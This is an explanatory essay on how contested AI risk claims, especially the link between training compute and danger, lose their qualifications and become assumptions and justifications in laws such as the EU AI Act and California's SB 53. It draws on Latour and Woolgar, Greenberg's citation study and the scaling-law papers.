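# How contested AI risk research becomes background assumption and then policy justification

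## What it means for a research claim to be contested, assumed and used to justify policy

Governments and companies that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often justify them with claims from research, such as that models trained with more computing power are more dangerous, or that AI helps people make biological weapons. Researchers may still be contesting such a claim when it is first published. As people repeat it, they tend to leave out its qualifications (its source, conditions, margin of error and degree of doubt). Some claims become background assumptions, which people rely on without arguing for them or citing evidence. Some become policy justifications, the reasons that officials give in public for a law or decision. The same thing can happen to claims that AI is limited or harmless. A claim that was unsettled when officials used it may still turn out to be true.

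### One claim in five versions

The supposed link between computing power and danger is a convenient example because its wording changed so much in just over two years. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed rules for frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They brought in computing power only to identify candidates, saying that "an initial way" to do so "could be" to look at models trained with some very large amount of it. They added that data and algorithms also matter, that their definition was too imprecise for regulation, and that some of the 24 authors preferred another one.

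The legislators who passed the European Union's AI Act in 2024 explained their computation threshold in a recital, a paragraph of reasons placed before the articles of a law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes the computation used in training as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act took effect. The recital omits the disagreement among researchers, but it keeps the date and the word "approximations" and calls for the threshold to be adjusted as technology changes.

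Article 51, the operative text, turns the approximation into a legal presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary.

An analysis of California's Senate Bill 53 for the California Assembly goes further and equates the developers of the most powerful and expensive models with those who use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power. The bill became law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't mention capability or danger. The legislature's findings do list dangers, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but they don't mention computing power.

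Other parts of the same statute retain some of the doubt. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, and one finding is that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future. The five texts also serve different purposes, and their similarity does not prove that one was based on another.

### The technical terms behind the example

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, as it processes data. Most of this arithmetic is floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers that can have fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second,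 or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared in connection with the EU's AI Act, describes two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's parameters.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size, data and training compute. Getting from lower loss to danger takes two more steps, and Heim and Koessler state both cautiously: improvements in loss tend to go with improvements in capability, and more capable models may pose greater risks if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong objectives. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They still recommend compute as a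 first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it.

The laws also count some compute that the research did not measure. Scaling laws describe the main training run, and Heim and Koessler saw no empirical basis for adding the compute that developers use for later refinements such as fine-tuning. The EU recital and the California statute both add it. The legislators have some justification, since estimates that Heim and Koessler cite suggest later refinements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

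A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as find flaws in software. It comes closer to measuring the danger itself but is harder to carry out, and nobody can run one on a model that does not exist yet. The US government took this approach in 2026. Executive Order 14409 calls for classified tests of cyber capability to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a reader has to check which meaning a document uses.

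### Latour and Woolgar's five types of statement

A vocabulary for these changes of wording comes from Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, a study of a hormone laboratory from the viewpoint of an anthropologist who doesn't understand the science. They sorted what the scientists wrote and said into five types:

1. Conjectures, which mostly appear at the ends of papers or in private conversation. One was a suggestion that part of the brain inhibits a certain hormone in goldfish.
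2. Claims with remarks about how much evidence there is, for instance that a certain reaction is unlikely but that little experimental evidence is available.
3. Statements wrapped in another statement about their standing, as when a review article has it that oxytocin "is generally assumed to be" the product of particular nerve cells.
4. Plain assertions that A has some relationship with B, the normal style of textbooks.
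5. Facts so obvious that nobody states them.

The last type is hard to notice until an outsider asks about it. One scientist was arguing from the behaviour of rats in "the grid test" when a colleague from another field asked what that was. The scientist explained, in the tone of a teacher, that an animal on neuroleptic drugs stays put on a vertical wire mesh while an untreated one climbs down, and then went back to his argument.

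Latour and Woolgar use "modality" for the words around a statement that show how certain it is, which is close to what "qualification" means here. Writing that the structure of a hormone "was reported to be X" is different from writing that it is X, and on their account much of a laboratory's work is persuading colleagues to replace the first form with the second. On the scale from conjecture to unstated assumption, the 2023 proposal about compute is near the bottom, with other hedged claims. California's definition is at the top, because it makes sense as a safety measure only if large amounts of compute are associated with danger, and the findings don't state that link.

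Statements can also move back down into open dispute, which is called a reopening. When one scientist was describing an experiment on a hormone, another objected that he might simply be measuring melatonin. Nobody had stated the assumption that he was not, and the objection opened it to doubt.

Latour and Woolgar themselves warn that grammar alone does not determine how factual a statement is. Depending on the context, deleting a reference may make a sentence look like plain fact or like an unsupported assertion, so counting the hedges in a document is only a first step.

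Latour and Woolgar also use the term "black box" for knowledge that people have separated from the circumstances of its creation. In a note, they give the example of the mass spectrometer, an instrument for analysing molecules. A scientist could in principle contest an argument that rests on it by disputing the theory built into the machine, but this would take so much work that in practice nobody does. A compute threshold can work in much the same way. A company lawyer can check whether a training run exceeds 10^26 operations without having a view on scaling laws.

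Kuukkanen, in *Demystification of early Latour*, reads the scale as a set of labels for how accepted and how stable a statement is. The scale does not measure truth. Lawson (2020), in *Has Latour Real-ly Unravelled the Real*, quotes the statement in *Laboratory Life* that facts and artefacts do not correspond to true and false statements. A claim can rise and be false, and the book's notes suggest how this can happen. Colleagues carefully checked each of the group's articles on somatostatin, because the hormone mattered for treating diabetes, but at first they would accept any article on endorphin as fact, however wild. A claim can also rise because the evidence for it is good, as happened with human-caused global warming. Latour and Woolgar also argued that reality cannot explain why a statement becomes a fact. Many scientists rejected that view, but the five types can be used without accepting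 it.

### A test for each stage

A claim is contested at a given date if people with relevant knowledge dispute it on evidence and its defenders have to answer them. Specialists' publications up to that date show whether this was so. Publicly expressed doubt alone does not make a claim contested. Latour (2004), in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, quotes a Republican strategist who acknowledged that the scientific debate on climate was closing against his side but advised it to keep stressing the lack of certainty. Latour calls this an artificially maintained controversy. The dispute over compute, by contrast, was real, because Heim and Koessler had to answer Hooker, who questioned compute as a proxy for risk in 2024 and had written the 2023 proposal with 23 others.

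To test whether a claim is a background assumption in a document, a reader can suppose that the claim is false and see whether the document's conclusions or requirements still make sense. If they do not, the next step is to look for an argument or citation that supports the claim, and to follow the references before deciding that there is none. For example, California's definition would pick out the wrong models if compute had nothing to do with danger. The findings in AGORA's copy contain no argument that the two are linked, but they refer to a report by a state working group, which the reader would need to check too.

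A claim is a policy justification when officials publicly offer it as a reason for what they are doing. Justifications are the easiest to find, since officials put them in recitals, findings and press releases. In the EU, the link between compute and capability is a justification, because officials give it in the recital as the reason for setting a threshold. In California, the same link is an assumption, and the justification is a different claim, that advanced AI developed carelessly could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. The legislators wrote only that "there is concern" about this. So the stages need not come in order, and officials can use a claim as a justification while it is contested and still has its qualifications.

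### What a background assumption is not

People also skip the argument when there is a scientific consensus, but they can produce the evidence when someone asks. A background assumption may or may not have a consensus behind it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler observed that regulators were increasingly relying on compute thresholds while the literature on them was still scarce, which suggests that regulators' reliance on thresholds had grown faster than the research on them.

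A working hypothesis is a claim that someone adopts provisionally and openly. For example, Anderljung and colleagues assumed that highly capable models would still need large resources. They listed this among their uncertainties and said that if it proved wrong, regulators might have to do more to control how people use the models.

A harm need only be possible and serious enough to justify precaution. The same authors said that existing models did not yet appear dangerous, but thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation could be. Pointing out that the danger is unproven does not refute a precaution, although people may still disagree about whether an unproven danger is a good enough basis for policy.

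A legal definition is neither true nor false, since a legislature can define a term as it likes, but it can cover models that need no regulation or miss models that do. Legislators may also knowingly choose a rough measure because it is workable. The California statute, for example, requires the yearly review to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold in a statute is therefore weak evidence that the people who voted for it thought compute was a good measure of danger.

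### Reasons and causes

The reason officials give for a decision may not be what caused it. Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use social science, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. In one, officials face a defined problem, lack some information, and act on a study that supplies it. Weiss thought this seldom happens, because the findings must be clear, arrive while officials are still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests.

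Weiss thought that research mostly works by "enlightenment": concepts and general ideas spread among informed people and slowly change how they think about an issue. Wrong generalisations spread this way along with right ones. Conaway quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than to "orient themselves to problems". People who have already taken a position can also use research to support it.

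These uses are hard for an outsider to distinguish. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls the notion of "use" elusive. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, proposed observable signs of different uses and applied them to immigration policy in the European Commission. Her categories only partly overlap with Weiss's and do not include gradual enlightenment.

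| What the organisation wants from research | What the research follows | Decision-makers' interest in it | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do its job better | Performance targets | Intensive | No obvious interest |
| To look credible | Only loosely tied to policy goals | Slight | Wide |
| To win an argument over policy | The lines of the dispute | In findings that help, less in methods | Selective |

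In a later piece for Power to Persuade, *Why 'real' policy impact is so difficult to evidence*, Boswell judged that most of the research used by immigration policy-makers in Britain, Germany and the European Commission probably served to bolster credibility or arguments. She allowed that this may be less true in more technical fields. AI policy is both technical and politically disputed, so it isn't obvious whether her finding applies there.

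Dates and drafts are often better evidence of whether research shaped a decision. The research must have reached officials before they decided, and ideally the drafts changed after it arrived. Enlightenment is slower and harder to trace. For example, a researchers' term may turn up in legislation years later without a citation. The word "frontier" in the title of California's statute could be an example, although a shared word cannot show who took it from whom. If the citations appear only once the text is fixed, or if officials keep the rule but change their reason for it when a study doesn't hold up, the research was probably not the cause.

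Dates help show which parts of California's law the working group's report could have influenced. The law's findings cite the report, and the California Assembly analysis describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. But the group published its final report in June 2025, and a legislator had introduced the bill in January. An earlier version, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had already targeted frontier models, so the final report cannot explain why legislators chose that target. It may well explain why the new bill was much narrower and relied on transparency. Comparing the January text with the enacted one would help to show whether it does.

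## How claims lose their qualifications as they are repeated

Researchers have usually repeated a research claim to one another before it reaches officials, and it can lose a qualification each time. They may cite only the studies that agree with the claim, cite a review article in place of the data, present a hypothesis as a finding, or simplify the claim for readers outside the field. Greenberg's study of a belief about a muscle disease found most of these practices in one group of papers.

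### Greenberg's citation network

Many specialists came to believe that in sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) studied how this belief had spread by collecting every PubMed-indexed paper in English that addressed it up to October 2007. The 242 papers he found made 675 citations on the point.

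He sorted the papers by whether they contained experimental data on the claim, and the citations by whether they supported it. Then he treated the papers as a network and counted the paths through it. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. The whole network had about 220,000 paths.

Greenberg also ranked the papers by authority, using a method like those search engines use to rank web pages. The top ten all endorsed the claim, but only four contained data on it. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

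### Leaving out the studies that disagree

Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers. Its researchers had also found two of the molecules in question in regenerating muscle from patients with other diseases, which suggests that these molecules are not specific to this disease.

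The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six critical papers received 6%. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical results. The laboratory that wrote two of the critical papers never cited one of them again, though its members cited other papers with data on beta amyloid 104 times.

Greenberg then simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also acknowledged the critical results available to them. In this simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked as authorities. Selective citation was therefore enough to explain why the claim looked so much better supported than its rival in the actual network.

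Authors can leave out contrary evidence without meaning to. The lecturer in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* used to cite three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders, but for a year or two forgot to mention a fourth with very different results, despite having worked with its authors. Greenberg thought that many authors in the network he studied may not have known of the critical data, because no review article mentioned them.

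Selection may also happen along party lines. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found few papers cited by both Republican and Democratic documents in a study of US congressional reports, hearings and think tank publications. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier estimate of 5%. The overlap could be low partly because the parties work on different subjects, so it is weaker evidence of bias than Greenberg's comparison of papers on a single claim.

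### Citing a review instead of the data

Citations supporting a claim can also grow much faster than the evidence for it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of citations supporting the beta amyloid claim grew sevenfold, and the number of supporting paths, or chains of citations, grew 777-fold. By 2007, the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Greenberg calls this kind of growth "amplification" when the added citations lead to papers with no data on the claim.

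One review article lay on 63% of all the citation paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. Four randomly chosen papers would have lain on about 8%. A newcomer who followed the references would therefore have found many papers that agreed with each other, and would have needed to look carefully to see that they depended on the same few experiments.

People who write policy documents also favour reviews. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) matched research publications with Overton, a database of documents from governments, think tanks and international organisations. According to a brief on that study in *Sci2Pol* (2025), a project on writing policy briefs with language models, policy documents had cited 8.2% of reviews and 4.4% of ordinary articles. Favouring reviews is often sensible, since a good review weighs many studies and a single experiment may mislead. In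 the myositis case, though, the reviews left out the critical data, and everyone who relied on them repeated the omission.

### Turning a hypothesis into a fact

Part of the myositis belief was that beta amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear. One paper had suggested only that certain deposits "may represent early changes", but later papers cited it as stating that the deposits come first. The claim had risen from a conjecture to a plain assertion on Latour and Woolgar's scale without any new experiment to support the change. Greenberg found 37 citations in support of statements about this timing, and nine of them were to papers that contained nothing about it.

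Some authors also changed what a result meant. One laboratory found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths supporting the claim.

Greenberg studied belief in the claim and did no experiments to test whether it was true. His results also depend on how he read each sentence, and he acknowledged that others could reasonably read some differently. A colleague checked the extraction of text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

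A study of two farming statistics suggests that repetition can add hedges as well as remove them. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) used Greenberg's method to trace two claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of the world's freshwater withdrawals. In about 9% of citation paths, an uncertain statement became a definite one, as when "40–45%" became 40%. In about 8%, authors added doubt that their source had not expressed.

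Authors added doubt almost as often as they removed it. The larger problem was missing evidence. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the two figures contained original data, and between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended at a document that had no data or didn't contain the figure. For instance, at least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations water report for the 40% figure, but that figure isn't in the report.

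### Summarising for people outside the field

A summary can copy a number correctly and still change the claim. One study that Puy and colleagues traced gave irrigation's share of global food production as about 40%, but its source had measured calories. Other authors confused water withdrawals with water consumption. Some of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers, where others can use it, but the water they consume is no longer available. Someone who reads that irrigation consumes 70% of the supply will think many river basins have little left to share, which the withdrawal figure doesn't imply.

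Puy and colleagues found that policy documents rarely give a source for either figure, so readers would have trouble catching such a mistake. Yet the World Bank, for example, has used the 70% figure to argue that water will have to move from irrigation to industry and households.

The researchers also recalculated both shares from the available data. For wheat and maize, irrigation's share of production ranged from 18% to 50%, with most estimates below 40%. Its share of withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, but 95% of the estimates fell between 70% and 85%. The water figure was therefore not wildly wrong and, if anything, a little low, but poor citation had hidden its uncertainty.

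### Why numbers travel better than arguments

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that people who don't know or trust one another can still agree on a number if it comes from rules that anyone can follow. He thought officials therefore turn to numbers when outsiders suspect them of favouritism, because a calculation seems to leave less room for personal judgement.

Readers can copy a number into a table or a law without its conditions, but to repeat an argument they have to follow its steps and notice its conditions. The developers of CLM4.5, a computer model, use the 70% irrigation figure to calculate soil moisture. The EU's AI Act puts the compute threshold in an article and the caveat about it in a recital.

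Officials may also ask for the simpler version. In one story, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The story appears in an essay about experts who overstate their certainty, which Curry (2018) posted on her blog. According to the essay, there is only weak evidence for the defence that the public cannot cope with uncertainty, since some people dislike some kinds of uncertainty but people differ a great deal. Policymakers can also keep ranges, as they did with climate scientists' estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

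### Who sees the uncertainty

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his book on nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie described how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's relationship to it. The people who make it see a fair amount of uncertainty, because they know how they arrived at the results. Its opponents, and people committed to a rival technology, see a lot. People who are committed to it but didn't make it see the least. On a graph with uncertainty on the vertical axis, these committed users sit in a dip, which gives the trough its name. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most.

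If the pattern holds for research claims, doubt should fade as a claim passes from researchers to the officials and advocates who rely on it, even if nobody intends to mislead. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe describes a similar experience in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*. She says that people who know more about climate models trust them less and test them harder, though she still relies on the models herself.

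MacKenzie drew the trough as a schematic picture, and fieldwork has since complicated it. In a 2005 study, Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who deal with them. She found that the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their own models' shortcomings. She also had trouble separating makers from users, because people at many sites contribute to a climate model.

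Her objection matters for AI, where one company may train a model, test it and advise legislators about the results. Its staff have seen the details, so they are worth consulting, but they may be too confident in their own methods. An official who wants to know how uncertain a result is would do better to also ask outside specialists who have worked with it.

### When doubt becomes costly

A claim can attract funding before the evidence is settled. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 grant proposals it had funded that related to the beta amyloid belief, and received nine. Eight contained selective citation or claims that their sources did not support. In one, the applicants justified their focus on the protein by citing its supposed early build-up, which their sources had presented only as a hypothesis or as likely.

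Greenberg suggested that the incentives reinforce one another. Funding agencies look for a strong hypothesis based on published literature, so repeating the accepted claim helps an applicant. Researchers who are funded then have a reason to read their results as confirming it. He thought the belief might be an information cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view even when their own information conflicts with it. Citation patterns are consistent with this, but they don't show what the authors were thinking.

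A rule can create similar pressure. If a legal duty depends on a number, anyone who doubts the number is also asking legislators to amend the law and companies to redo their compliance plans. An agency that has defended the number in public also has its reputation to protect. Review clauses, such as the yearly one in California's statute, make doubts easier to raise by setting a time when officials have to consider them.

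Agencies also have legal reasons to collect references. Tran and colleagues describe Love's analysis of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies left the binding text unchanged in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love argued that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A long list of references in a rule is therefore poor evidence that the cited research shaped it.

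### AI research in policy documents

In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 policy documents related to AI and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. They separated direct citations from indirect ones, in which one policy document cites another that cites the research. They found that indirect influence was important and that intergovernmental organisations were key intermediaries. These organisations' reports may play the same role for governments that the four reviews played for myositis specialists, although the counts alone don't show that claims lost qualifications along the way.

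The same people also tend to be cited repeatedly. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) covers 230,737 papers, in AI and other fields, that intergovernmental organisations cited from 2015 to 2023. An author's previous citation by such organisations was a crucial predictor of further citation by them. Citations within AI research are similarly concentrated. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), after adjusting for topic, a company paper on generative AI had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 2% for an academic paper. Good papers also attract citations, so concentration alone is not a sign of distortion, but it does mean that an error in a prominent paper can spread widely.

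The evidence people send to regulators is often very new. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources from 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the comment was submitted. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the distinct preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, which suggests that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical references, at least through this channel.

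A preprint can be correct, and people who cite a peer-reviewed paper can drop its caveats just as easily. Checking whether the caveats survived requires comparing the wording of a policy document with that of its source, as Greenberg did for papers and grant proposals. Even simpler checks are uncommon. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) notes that few quantitative studies have examined whether the research cited in policy documents is relevant to them.

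## How training compute became a legal measure of dangerous AI

The claim that models trained with more compute are more dangerous grew out of research on prediction errors rather than danger. In 2020 and 2022, researchers published formulas for how a language model's prediction errors fall as developers use more compute to train it. By the end of 2023, officials in Washington and Brussels had put specific amounts of compute into rules on dangerous AI, and US state legislators later reused one of the numbers. Defenders of these thresholds see them as a first filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely. Some of the laws fit that description better than others. None of the public documents that introduced the two numbers shows that danger begins at either one.

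### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each one's loss, or prediction error, in guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. When the researchers spent each amount of compute as efficiently as they could, the loss followed a simple formula:

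L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. By this formula, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and twice as much cuts it by a little over 3%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar diminishing returns for model size and data, where each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent. The gains were small but regular over about eight orders of magnitude, so developers could use small models to forecast the loss of much larger ones.

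Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, and that the trend had to level off eventually because nobody can predict language perfectly. They left it to later research to determine whether lower loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". Two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 9 × 10^23 operations, and they expected the laws to break down by then, although they thought this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Both thresholds that governments later adopted are above that range.

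The contradiction came from how Kaplan's group divided compute between bigger models and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this division was wrong. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's group would have made the model 5.5 times bigger and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly three. The earlier experiments had used the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in every run, which made models trained on less data look worse than they could have been.

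To test their version, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On a broad exam-style test, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. These were the only two comparable runs they had at large scale, and each used about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. The EU's threshold is about 17 times that, and the American one about 170 times.

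### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual rule of thumb for training compute also comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to see how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. Total training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens:

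C ≈ 6 × N × D

By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13), just over the American threshold. The table applies the rule to three earlier models, using sizes and token counts from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
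| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 |

The rule is approximate. Hoffmann's more detailed count for Gopher is 5.76 × 10^23, about 14% higher than the rule's estimate. When the threshold is a round power of ten, an error of this size matters only to developers close to it.

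### An example in an appendix

The main text of Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 proposal on frontier AI mentioned only "some very large amount" of compute. In an appendix on legal definitions, they considered several options but wrote that "we do not have a definite recommendation." One option was to treat any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations, as having the potential for dangerous capabilities. They thought there was good reason to expect compute to correlate with the likelihood of danger.

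They also saw that a fixed threshold would become outdated, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as algorithms improve. They suggested lowering the threshold over time according to a formula.

The number appears again in the appendix, where it marks a possible exemption: regulators could promise not to regulate any model trained with fewer than "(say)" 10^26 operations, so that small companies and academics would know they were not covered. This is a weaker claim than the first, because an exemption assumes only that models below the line are probably harmless, not that models above it are dangerous. According to a footnote, 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more. The appendix doesn't explain why 10^26 is a better example than 10^25 or 10^27.

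### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). One of its examples is helping non-experts make biological weapons.

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models companies would have to report, and to update the criteria regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These thresholds were explicitly provisional, but in the meantime compute alone determined which models companies had to report. The section that sets them contains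 neither the "for example" of the 2023 proposal nor any statement about how compute relates to danger.

A separate provision, on foreigners who rent American computing power, went further by treating training compute as a legal finding about what a model can do, rather than just a reason to examine it. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a large enough computing cluster "shall be considered to have potential capabilities" useful for malicious hacking.

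The section gives no reason either for the biological threshold, which is a thousand times lower than the general one. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds in general, were unsure whether one made sense for biology. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover a great many developers. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and their scaling laws were much less well established than those of general-purpose models.

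President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article.

### The EU's presumption

The EU added the threshold late in the negotiations over the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) recounts that the category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" first appeared in the political agreement of December 2023. That agreement already presumed that models trained with more than 10^25 operations had high-impact capabilities.

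Under the final Act, a model trained with enough compute "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this definition compares models with each other, by this wording the leading models of any year would qualify, whether or not they could do anything dangerous. Compute is only evidence of capability. The Act itself links capability to risk by classifying any model with high-impact capabilities as one with systemic risk.

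A developer may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Summaries of the Act soon left out some of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that the Act "classifies" models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and doesn't mention the presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses the name "compute threshold condition" for the requirement that a model match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, as if training compute were capability itself and not a proxy for it.

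Some accounts also got the unit wrong. Kutterer defines FLOPs in a footnote as operations per second, and so does KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report on the American threshold. The executive order uses operations per second only in its separate rule on computing clusters, which covers those capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

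### The American states

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024. It used the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations and added a minimum cost of $100 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes a rule under which someone else's model, once fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, counted as a new model with its own obligations.

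Wiener told the Associated Press that 10^26 was a clear way to exclude many models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". The order had given no reason for the number. Wiener's reason is the exemption argument from the 2023 appendix. It is a reason not to set the threshold lower, but it tells us little about the models above the threshold, since hardly any existed yet.

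After the governor's veto, the successor bill, SB 53, kept the 10^26 compute threshold but dropped the cost from its definition of a frontier model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators passed it in June 2025, also used 10^26, but it kept a minimum computing cost of $100 million and added a provision for distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. The provision addresses a known gap in compute thresholds, because distillation can produce a capable model with little compute.

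In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that 10^26, which had been an example in an appendix two years earlier, "has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny".

### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

Little is on record about how either number was chosen. For 10^25, the best evidence is *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a news report on a Commission briefing to journalists after the December 2023 agreement. The Commission said it had picked the number to capture the current generation of frontier models, but the calculation is not on record. The Commission also said lawmakers had not considered whether particular models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, would be covered. Kutterer reports that a Commission text had guided the agreement but was not publicly available.

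The section of the executive order that sets the 10^26 threshold doesn't state its purpose. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number arbitrary. Anderljung and colleagues had published the same number as an example three months before the order, but a shared round number is weak evidence of borrowing. Hoffmann and colleagues had also used it when they wrote that a trillion-parameter model would probably be a poor use of any compute budget below 10^26, but they were giving advice on efficiency, not assessing danger.

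Both thresholds make sense in relation to GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator who chooses 10^25 should have concluded that models like GPT-4 already need oversight, while one who chooses 10^26 should believe that no existing model has worrying capabilities. They read the American threshold as intended for future models. Their reconstruction is plausible, but it describes what regulators should have thought and is not based on the regulators' own accounts.

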